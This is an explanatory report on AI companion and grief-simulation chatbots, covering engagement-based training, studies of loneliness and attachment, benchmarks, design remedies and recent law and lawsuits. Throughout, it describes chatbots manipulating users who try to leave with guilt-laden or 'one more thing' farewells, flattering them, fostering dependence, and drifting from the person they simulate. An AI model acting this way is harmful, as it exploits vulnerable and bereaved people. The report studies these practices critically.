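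These results still count against using engagement as a reward. A company that judged its versions by the first conversation would overestimate the friendlier chatbot's lasting appeal almost threefold. Tuning the warmth more carefully would not solve the problem, because appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5, on a scale where 0 is ordinary Llama and 1 is the most effusive version. A company that tuned warmth for engagement would therefore tend to settle near the level that attaches people most, and its usage data would not show that they were no better off. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on the same scale.

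People whom the researchers assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotional subjects were about the same and those who discussed politics were somewhat better off. This suggests the gap came more from political conversations helping than from emotional ones doing harm. But the comparison with the separate group is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation study or the month-long one.

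### Why heavy users look worse off

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who used it most ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than the others, even after adjusting for each person's starting scores.

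However, the participants chose how long to talk. Suppose the daughter's sister moves abroad in the second week of such a study. The daughter becomes lonelier and spends more time with her simulated mother. Her score at the start can't account for this, so the researchers would find that more use went with more loneliness, even if the conversations had made her less lonely than she would otherwise have been. Li and colleagues make the general point that when someone grows isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both.

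The trial's randomized comparisons are less alarming. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those with text, yet they ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent once the researchers adjusted for time spent talking. That adjustment is questionable because the voice affected how long people talked, and the advantage faded among the heaviest users. But at such low levels of use, a design that increased use did no obvious harm.

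The researchers also assigned topics at random. With the same adjustment for time, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the chatbot. Participants as a whole became a little less lonely over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could be the reason.

The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day, which is little for someone who talks to a companion every night. A survey in OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reached heavier users, with 1,743 "power users" among its 4,076 respondents. They were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend. Because people chose whether to answer, those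 with strong feelings may have been more likely to take part.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. People who were still using chatbots intensively at the second survey tended to have lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. But these measures all came from the second survey, so people who were already unhappy or isolated may simply have used chatbots more. Intensive use in the first survey did not by itself predict lower wellbeing a year later.

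The effect is also modest. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense had wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced human contact. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, mostly because the others had left the recruitment site, and Zhang and colleagues could only partly correct for this dropout.

### Time with other people

A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence that chatbots can affect people's relationships. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Some used a chatbot that affirmed their views, others used one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, and a further group used no chatbot. The study had 1,364 participants in all.

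People who used the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They spent just as much time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. That gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. Still, a daughter whose simulated mother always takes her side might find her sister harder to get along with than before.

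When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. It would presumably win an A/B test too, for the same reasons.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about the difference between the 50th and 46th percentiles. That group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

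Zhao and colleagues also found no change in mood or in wellbeing more broadly. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT chiefly for productivity rather than company, and some had to go back to asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. The trial also had weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the other group. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join, which probably kept out the most attached users.

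A chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening, as Jessie did, and still make someone lonelier over the months by taking the place of small contacts with other people. No experiment has yet made some regular companion users stop while others continued, and followed both groups for long enough to show whether this happens.

### Attachment and addiction

Psychologists look for four signs of attachment: people want to be near someone, suffer when separated from them, turn to them for comfort, and gain from them the confidence to go out into the world. De Freitas finds all four among companion users, though the evidence for the last is weakest. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to any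 person in their lives.

De Freitas thinks attachment can do people good, and it isn't harmful in itself. The greater concern in the review is that a companion that acts hurt or needy also draws on people's urge to look after others. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives may be especially susceptible. This is still a prediction, but it fits the earlier suggestion that guilt might keep the daughter talking to her simulated mother.

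Some users describe their habit as an addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about such habits and sorted them into three types: escapist role-play, substitute companionship and endless questioning. Users reported familiar symptoms of addiction, such as conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop. The paper also quotes Character.AI's account-deletion screen, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

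Because Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction, they can't estimate how common it is, and the posters had usually diagnosed themselves. Critics doubt that "addiction" is the right word, since there is little evidence that most heavy users suffer serious consequences. Either way, retention data don't distinguish someone who keeps reinstalling an app against their own wishes from a satisfied returning user.

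### Simulations in grief therapy

According to one influential model of grief, healthy mourners alternate between dwelling on the loss, by remembering and yearning, and rebuilding their lives, by learning new skills and forming new relationships. Getting stuck in either raises the risk of prolonged grief disorder. A simulated mother mainly helps with remembering, so it could help a daughter who has been avoiding her grief but hold back one who already does little besides remember.

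Hatherley and colleagues argue that therapists could use simulations to help grieving clients. In the empty chair exercise, a client talks to a chair as though the dead person were sitting in it, and a simulation of that person could reply. Making the simulation could also serve as art therapy, like making a scrapbook. A therapist could prepare the client, watch how they reacted and stop if it went badly.

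The proposal considers five ethical objections and concludes that none rules out therapeutic use, but it does not consider current simulations ready for clinics. It calls for research because nobody has established that the method is safe or effective. Other scholars worry about dependency, or about simulating people who never agreed to it. Some would treat these products like medical devices and make them available only through clinicians. That would protect some vulnerable users, but it would also take the simulation away from people who, like the woman with the "crutch", use it as a private comfort and may never see a therapist.

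### What a drifting parent could cost

If the simulated mother gradually became warmer, the daughter's memories of her might change too, as the interviews for *Remember You* suggest. One woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied that it had been very windy that day and that the woman had wrapped her own scarf around her grandmother's neck. Afterwards the woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had invented it.

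Mourners also soften their memories without training playing a part. Another woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern and stubborn side because she didn't want him to be like that. She had also corrected his simulation, telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." So a user can both want the simulation to be accurate and idealise it. Training for engagement could add to the idealising, but nothing in the interviews links the changes in memory to how a company trained its model.

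False forgiveness is harder to identify. Suppose the daughter and her mother had quarrelled over the sale of the family house and never reconciled. If the daughter had apologised, her real mother might have said, "Well, it's done now," and changed the subject. A simulation that had drifted might forgive her at once, and again every time she asked. In the empty chair exercise without a chatbot, the client has to imagine the answer from what she knew of her mother, whereas the chatbot's answer may depend more on what other users liked to hear.

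The woman who had felt guilty about her grandmother did feel forgiven, and it helped her. The real grandmother might well have forgiven her too. Nobody has documented a case in which training led a simulation to grant forgiveness that the real person would have refused, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove one.

The third danger is that the daughter stays in mourning because she can always put off accepting her mother's death. Li and Lan warn that long reliance on a deadbot might lead people to avoid facing the loss, but they did not observe this. Most of their 26 participants reported relief, and many were wary of depending on the chatbot too much. However, Li and Lan recruited on social media, where people who liked their deadbots may have been easier to find. Two participants had been using theirs for two years, but that alone doesn't show they were failing to accept the loss,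 since many people visit a grave for much longer. To find out whether deadbots prolong grief, researchers would have to follow bereaved people with and without one for a year or more. Ideally they would decide at random who was offered one, because people who are struggling to let go may be the most likely to try it.

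## Changing what is rewarded, tested and built

A company doesn't have to wait for such studies to change the reward it trains a companion on, check the persona after each update, test for clinging before a release, and redesign the app the model runs in.

### Changing the reward

The simplest change is to stop rewarding long conversations. Chai's tests suggest that a company that does this need not lose many users, since the reward model that predicted retries kept more users than the one that predicted continuation. A company that still wants to reward message counts can cap the number that counts, say at ten a day. A hook that stretches the daughter's evening from ten messages to fifteen would then earn no extra reward. The cap wouldn't protect people who send fewer than ten messages a day, and the company would still gain by bringing everyone back the next day.

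Another option is to leave goodbyes out of the training data. Under Chai's rule with *K* set to 1, every remaining reply in a conversation that ends with "Night, Mum" would be labelled 1, because the daughter's goodnight also counts as a message. Goodbyes are rare enough that the company would probably lose less than 1% of its data.

This leaves two gaps. The mother's own closing line, "Right, I'll let you get on", would still get a 0 whenever the daughter put her phone down without answering, so the company would have to find and drop those lines as well. A reward model trained without goodbyes would also still score the replies to them. It would probably give questions higher scores because questions did well elsewhere, so the company would have to stop using its scores whenever someone was leaving.

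Rewarding the system for engagement over months instead of minutes removes the tactics that drive people away. But it can also favour pleading with someone who is leaving for good, or slowly changing what users like, as the earlier examples showed.

A company could also ask people later whether their time with the chatbot was well spent. A hook that works by annoying people should do badly on that question, but the result depends on whom the company asks. In this invented example, 1,000 people start with each of two versions, and the company counts them three months later.

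| | Version that clings | Version that lets people go |
|---|---|---|
| Still using it | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, call the time well spent | 320 | 240 |
| Have left | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, call the time well spent | 150 | 350 |
| Everyone who calls it well spent | 470 | 590 |

A survey of current users would show 80% satisfaction for both versions, but a larger number of satisfied users for the clinging one. The other version does better only if the company also counts people who left, some of whom had said what they needed to say. People who have deleted an app seldom answer its surveys, so including them would take some effort.

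A survey can reward dependence even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose the daughter would rate an evening with the simulation 6 out of 10 and one with her sister 7. After a year with a simulated mother who always takes her side, she finds her sister tiresome and rates those evenings 5. She still rates the simulation 6, and can truthfully call it the best part of her week. Her best evening has dropped from 7 to 6, but the survey records a contented, loyal user. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect in this direction among people who used an affirming chatbot.

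It would be better to ask about her life as a whole and compare the answers between randomly assigned versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a simple comparison needs roughly this many people per version:

*n* = 15.7/*d*²

Detecting a difference as small as 0.05 requires about 6,300 people per version. Chai's month-long tests started with at least 10,000, so a large company could run such a test if most people answered, but a small grief-bot company could not.

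Companies already say they aim for something better than engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came for, though it also tracked whether they returned. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organises its guidance for models around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, has argued that companions should optimise for human flourishing rather than engagement.

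These stated aims may well be sincere, but they don't show which measure a company uses to decide what to release. OpenAI set its target of 5% more daily users two months after the August statement. Replika trains on users' votes, and people can like a message that does nothing to help them flourish. A stated aim would be more credible if the company also published the measure it used and an example of a popular version it had rejected.

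### Holding a simulated person to a fixed reference

Even training on a perfect measure of users' welfare wouldn't keep the simulated mother like the real one, because her daughter might be better off with someone kinder. A company that promises a likeness needs something fixed to compare the simulation with, such as letters, recordings or the judgement of people who knew her.

To run such a test, the company could write 200 prompts before the daughter starts using the simulation. About 100 would be ordinary remarks about work, the garden or the weather. In another 60, the daughter would be wrong about something or want her mother to take sides. The last 40 would be goodbyes, including a few in which she says she is leaving for good. After every update, the company would send the same prompts to the new version, with the same description and memories.

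Two relatives, and two strangers who have read the letters, then score the replies without knowing which version wrote them. They mark whether each reply is warm, whether it disagrees where the real mother would have, and whether it lets the daughter leave. The company also mixes in some of the mother's real sentences, which the model has never seen. If the relatives mark these real sentences as too cold, their memory of her has probably softened, and the company should trust their other scores less.

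The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | The real mother, from letters and recordings | Simulation at launch | After six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm replies | 20% | 24% | 38% |
| Disagrees when the daughter is wrong | 60% | 52% | 33% |
| Lets her go at the first goodbye | 95% | 93% | 75% |

The first two columns show how good the likeness was to begin with, and the last shows how far it has drifted. The company has to compare each update with the first two columns, not just with the previous update. When 20% of replies are warm, two sets of 200 replies have to differ by about 8 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The slow drift in the earlier example of monthly A/B tests would go undetected in every monthly comparison, and even the 7 points gained over a year might be missed. Five drafts for each prompt would lower the threshold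 to 3.5 points at best. The goodbyes need the extra drafts most because, with only 40 replies, a rise in hooks from 5% to 19% would mean going from two hooks to seven or eight.

The reference also has problems. People write letters more carefully than they talk, and a mother may have been brisk with one child and soft with another. Some families have only a few birthday cards. Relatives' time is limited too, so a company with thousands of simulations would probably have a language model do the routine scoring and ask relatives only when the scores changed.

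When a simulation fails the test, the company can repeat the fine-tuning on the mother's messages, add examples of her replies to the description, or keep the simulation on the old model for a while. If none of that works, it can at least tell the daughter that the simulation failed. If she has asked for a warmer mother, the company can use the same test to check that the warmth stays at the level she set.

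### What existing tests measure

Researchers have built several benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing models) that cover parts of this problem. None of those described here measures how closely a simulation matches the real person, and most test general models rather than companion apps.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behaviour, and had three other models judge the replies. "User retention" appeared in 77% of the relevant replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Sycophancy appeared in only 13%. The models tested are now old. The paper also defined retention as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, so the figure doesn't measure how often models tried to stop users leaving or ended messages with a question.

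In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) identified kinds of behaviour in 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They then had language models write 368 prompts to match, 12 of which concern grief. All four models they tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues concluded that boundaries weaken just as users become more vulnerable, though with vulnerable users Claude 4 set few boundaries and o3-mini set more. Each test was a single message and reply, so it couldn't show what happens when the user comes back and presses further.

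Newer benchmarks use whole conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had a language model play teenagers and adults in conversations of up to six turns with ten recent models. They ran 60 conversations to test each behaviour. The models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1 of 60 conversations. They avoided pet names in 8 of 60, encouraging isolation in 14 of 60, and excessive flattery in 22 of 60.

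The one-in-60 figure needs careful interpretation. The simulated users were told to keep pushing when a model deflected them. An invitation to continue can also be harmless, and "let me know how the interview goes" might well count as one. On the part of the benchmark devoted to emotional dependence, the ten models avoided the harmful behaviours in 35% of conversations on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 60%. A gap that wide suggests that developers can reduce these behaviours.

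*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the gradual process described in this report. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a recently widowed 58-year-old called Ray who starts with small talk. In conversations of up to 12 turns, the user treated the chatbot more and more as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In a control condition, the same user did none of these. When all three escalated together, six of the eight models tested encouraged the relationship significantly more than in the control. Models from the same company behaved similarly, so training choices may matter more than model size.

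Their most useful finding is that the two language models used as judges agreed fairly well on which models were worse than others, but much less on whether a given model had changed, because they used the low end of the scale differently. Their scores had a correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but within a single model the correlation averaged only 0.47. On 10 of the 24 comparisons between an escalating user and the control, the two judges' scores led to opposite conclusions. The test of the simulated mother also compares a model with itself, so a company that relied on one automated judge could wrongly find drift or miss it. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking of models as reliable and the size of the effects as dependent on the judge.

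Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish warmth from real support in *CompanionBench*. They trained a simulated user on real conversations and gave it information to reveal only if the chatbot earned its trust. In their illustration, a woman says she is terrified of her coming marriage. The warmest-sounding reply calls her "sweetheart" and tells her the fear is normal, and she withdraws. She says more when a plainer reply recognises that she is afraid of losing control of her life.

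Liu and colleagues tested 28 models with 500 such users in Chinese and English. Almost all the models were good at recognising feelings. They were worse at helping people manage those feelings and at challenging them kindly, and weaker models struggled to stay with an uncertainty instead of rushing to fix it. Three models specialised for role-play, including one from MiniMax, came near the bottom. GPT-4o, which users had begged OpenAI to keep, came second to last in both languages. Either people can love a chatbot that supports them poorly, or the experts' idea of good support misses something users value. It is hard to tell which, because Liu and colleagues haven't yet compared their scores with those of human counsellors.

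Their measure counts it as a success when a user reveals more, which would also suit a company that wanted people to stay. They suggest using parts of the benchmark as a reward in training. That could produce better companions, but a model trained on a test will do well on it whether or not it has improved elsewhere. Williams and colleagues similarly found that safety training improved a chatbot's test scores but did little to stop the harm.

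None of these benchmarks covers a companion app as users experience it, with its own instructions, months of memories and notifications. The De Freitas audit is still the best template for testing how apps respond to goodbyes, because it tested the products themselves. A company could run it before every release and repeat it on accounts with hundreds of past conversations. The company could also stage conversations in which the user already has what they came for, and count how often the chatbot tries to keep the conversation going.

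### Exits, limits and settings

Some protections don't depend on the model's training. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, stop adding a question to every message, and match the user's level of intimacy instead of raising it. An app could enforce the first by recognising a goodbye and sending a reply from an approved list. For the simulated mother, the list could come from her own messages. The app would also have to hold back its notifications, because one sent the next morning could draw the user back.

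Matching a user's intimacy suits an invented companion better than a simulation of a real person. The mother didn't match her daughter's affection, so a simulation that did would be less like the mother.

De Freitas instead thinks designers can keep the features that make an attachment secure, such as steady availability, empathy and validation, and remove those that exploit people's urge to look after others, such as a chatbot acting hurt when the user leaves. This distinction gives designers and auditors a fairly clear test for any feature. But he may judge validation too favorably, given Ibrahim and colleagues' findings on chatbots that always affirm.

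A session limit would most help people who talk for hours. The simulated mother could keep to it in character, since the real one ended calls after about ten minutes. But a limit can become a sales tool, as it did for the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who had to pay to make up with her companion. A limit that users set in advance and can't pay to lift that evening would avoid this. It would also need an exception so that the app doesn't end a conversation with someone in crisis before pointing them to help.

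A warmth setting would let the daughter choose between options such as "as she was" and "warmer than she was". The company would have to test each level separately, since a warmer simulated mother may also be less honest. Many people never change the settings, so the default matters. If the company picks it by A/B test, it will again be selecting for engagement.

### Planned endings

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied what happens when relationships with companions end. They collected more than 300,000 posts from five Reddit forums, used a language model to pick out those that seemed to concern an ending, and analysed about 800 by hand.

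People's reactions depended more on how they explained the technical change than on the change itself. Many thought of the companion as separate from the company's software, so after an update they believed the real one was still trapped inside. Those who thought the change could be undone often spent a long time trying, by moving old chats to other services or looking for ways around the new restrictions. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

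People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, even when leaving hurt. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who choose to leave may already be readier to let go, and those who leave contentedly may never post. The paper is also inconsistent, since a summary table lists repeated attempts to fix things as the common response to these endings too.

From this, Poonsiriwong and colleagues derived four principles. Endings should be explicit, people should have room to mourn and to move on, role-play should serve as practice for human relationships, and the app should steer users towards other people. In their mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, which people expect to drift away. When the user contacts a friend despite being anxious, the app suggests it may be time to finish and lists what she has learned. They also propose that companies phase in changes,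 run old and new models side by side, and let people keep a copy of their conversations.

Nobody has tested these designs on users. The cloud may irritate people who didn't ask to be taught social skills. The researchers also acknowledge that some users have no accepting friends or family to return to.

The idea also needs changing for grief bots. A simulated mother can't be a cloud, and a cheerful message about personal growth would be grotesque in her voice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that keeping up a bond with a lost companion could feed rumination, but such a bond is ordinary for bereaved people, so the ending should probably concern only the software. A neutral screen could confirm that the simulation will stop, return the letters and recordings, offer a copy of the conversations, and let the daughter decide whether the simulation says a last goodbye. If it does, it should sound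 like her mother and should not ask her to reconsider.

### Losing users and changing what they love

Companies can reasonably object that they would lose users to warmer products. In the earlier example, a company that refused to add warmth would end up with about a sixth fewer active users. Most of those who left would be comfort-seekers, and they might go to an app with no safeguards.

The objection is stronger against removing warmth than against removing hooks. Pleading put people off in the farewell experiments, so dropping it should lose a company nothing in the long run, though dropping the "one more thing" line would lose it real engagement. A faithful simulation of someone's mother would also lose some customers, but a service that sells likeness has a reason to protect it, and it can openly offer the warmer version to those who want it.

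The other objection is that sudden change hurts people whichever direction it takes. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described their companions as cold or "lobotomized". When the companion app Soulmate closed later that year, some users held digital funerals. De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts before and after the Replika update and the replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, and people who saw the chatbot as a partner suffered most.

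If a company discovers that the simulated mother has drifted over a year and restores her old manner overnight, the daughter may feel that her mother has turned against her. Restoring it gradually without saying so would mean secretly changing her mother again. The company could instead explain what happened, show the daughter some replies from both versions, and let her use either for a few months. That costs money, and a small company that rents its model may not be able to offer both versions once the developer has withdrawn the old one.

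## What laws and courts require of companion products

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, but neither state's law requires a company to keep a simulation of a user's mother true to the real person, or to tell the user when an update has changed it. Most of the rules cover what companies must show users, such as a notice that they are talking to software or the number of a crisis line. A few newer rules ban particular ways of keeping children talking, but hardly any address the reward signal that can teach a chatbot to do this.

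### Notices and crisis protocols

New York's first AI companion law, Article 47, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. New York's second law, Article 48, is much stricter but protects only minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws on the texts of all three laws: California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

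| | California SB 243 | New York Article 47 | New York Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is a machine | Adults only if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always, with a reminder every three hours | Everyone, at most once a day at the start and then every three hours | Bans any suggestion that the chatbot is human, alive or has human feelings |
| Suicide and self-harm | Crisis protocol | Crisis protocol | Bans content that encourages or assists either |
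| Keeping users talking | Break reminders for known minors | No rule | Bans flattery, emotional appeals and some engagement |
| Penalties | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $25,000 per violation |

The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), describes its aim as addressing the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots, but the final text has no rules about flattery, goodbyes or training. An earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators dropped that requirement. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The public will learn that number, but not how the chatbots respond to people who want to leave.

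Article 47 applies to systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering the user, keeping up a dialogue about personal matters and asking unprompted questions about emotions. A faithful simulation of the reserved mother might fall outside it, because the mother seldom asked how her daughter felt. After a year of training that rewards continued conversation, the simulation might ask every night, but the company could still argue that it hadn't designed the simulation to do so.

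### Whether a notice changes anything

Lawmakers favor disclosure rules. Most of the 2025 chatbot proposals focused on transparency, safety protocols and protecting young people, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). In Europe, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies since August 2026 to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

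De Freitas argues that such notices do little for companion users, who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Much of the evidence supports him, since chatbots have moved or comforted people who knew what they were talking to. California more or less accepts his point by making an exception for adults who wouldn't be misled, so the daughter may never see a notice.

A notice can still help a child, or someone who has started to believe that the character is a real person. But it would help the daughter only if it contained something she didn't already know. A company could tell her that it chose the current version because more people came back to it, or that her mother's replies had become warmer since the spring. This might work, because the farewell experiments found that curiosity was less effective at keeping people from leaving when they thought they were being manipulated. None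 of the three American laws in the table requires companies to disclose this kind of information.

### Tactics banned for minors

Article 48 lists twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery and emotional appeals. A chatbot talking to a minor also may not imply that it has a personal relationship with the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It may not use personal information that is from an earlier session or more than twelve hours old.

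Under these rules, a company could hardly sell a simulated mother to a 16-year-old in New York. The simulation couldn't call itself the user's mother, and it would be unlawful for it to ask on Wednesday about Tuesday's dentist appointment. This protects teenagers from a clinging simulated parent, but it may be too restrictive for a bereaved child who would have used the simulation carefully with a counsellor.

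The list also fits some tactics from the farewell audit better than others. "I exist solely for you, remember?" is plainly an emotional appeal, but "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the line that kept people chatting longest, may not be. Washington State's HB 2225, a 2026 law that also takes effect in January 2027, deals with goodbyes more directly. It bars chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation or delete an account.

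Article 48 will affect adults too. A company can offer the banned features only to users it has established are not minors, and it can't rely on a user's word alone. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check age, including one that doesn't rely on government identification. Even if the daughter is 45, she would have to prove that she is an adult before her mother could speak to her.

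California's next law took a different approach. In September 2026, the state required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they had tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An auditor could in principle ask what a company rewards in training, which nobody can learn from reading a chatbot's replies.

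### Rules that reach the goal of training

One clause of Article 48 comes close to regulating the reward signal. It bans outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that supersedes the chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company can still train for engagement as long as the guardrails hold. The company also writes its own guardrails. If it has no rule about goodbyes, the clause would do little to limit how the chatbot responds when a user tries to leave.

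New York's attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it. If a company used such data to train a model shared by all its characters, it could lose that model.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft barred companies from designing these services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. Companies also had to give users an easy way to leave, stop the service when users asked to go, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get separate consent to train on their conversations. Final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, so the draft shows what the regulator wanted but may not match the exact wording now in force.

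A company can comply on paper with a ban on designing for dependence by naming retention as its target, as Chai Research did, and never mentioning dependence. The rule about leaving would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could send the service a few hundred goodbyes and count how often it continued the conversation.

The draft also prohibited services that simulate the relatives of elderly users. If the daughter counted as elderly, she couldn't have had a simulated mother, even a faithful one.

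### Character.AI in court

The best-known American case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She alleged, among other things, that it had used addictive design features to draw him in, according to the office of Senator Padilla, who sponsored SB 243.

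In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including those for product liability, negligence and unfair trade practices, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

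The ruling decided whether the case could go ahead, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. No jury tested them, because the company settled this case and several other families' cases in January 2026. The ruling shows other plaintiffs how to frame a claim, but it does not establish that the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of states later cited Kentucky's complaint in the bankruptcy court, alleging that the company had marketed itself as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The company had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, which normally pauses private lawsuits. States can usually go on enforcing consumer law, but they have to wait with other creditors for any money.

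Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia then opposed the transfer of users' data in the sale, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The judge made the company reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder Smirks and Pangs, Harrison Dupré reported. Smirks and Pangs won the auction, but under the terms announced on 2 December it will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

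Adults' chat histories will move to the new owner so that users can keep talking to their characters, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The sale also includes the AI models. If Character.AI trained any of them on teenagers' conversations, leaving teenagers' accounts out of the sale won't remove what the models learned.

### A sentence that nobody wrote

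Suppose the simulated mother answers "Night, Mum" with "I do get lonely when you go". The daughter would find it difficult to sue the company for fraud, because fraud generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. No employee wrote the line, and perhaps none has ever read it.

Product liability avoids this problem because courts examine the product's design instead of anyone's state of mind. Depending on the state, a court may ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The daughter's lawyer would argue that the reward signal is the design at issue and that a list of approved farewells is the reasonable alternative. This argument also fits Judge Conway's distinction, since the character expressed the plea, while the decision to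 reward continued conversation is part of the app's design.

The lawyer would still have to show that the lonely farewell came from training for engagement, since it might have come from novels. The company holds the evidence that would settle this. The best proof would be the test described earlier, run with the reward model on and then off. Courts can order a company to hand over records, but a company that never ran the test has no results to hand over. Product liability also mostly compensates for physical injury, so a daughter who had lost some sleep, or whose memory of her mother had changed, would probably get nothing.

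Consumer law defines harm more broadly. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Intent isn't part of the test, and a small harm to many people can count as substantial. In the farewell experiment, "one more thing" kept people about 82 seconds longer than a plain goodbye. If a million users saw that line every evening, they would spend nearly 23,000 extra hours a day in the app, without enjoying it more. It's unclear whether a court would treat lost minutes as an injury, and companies would argue that anyone can close an app.

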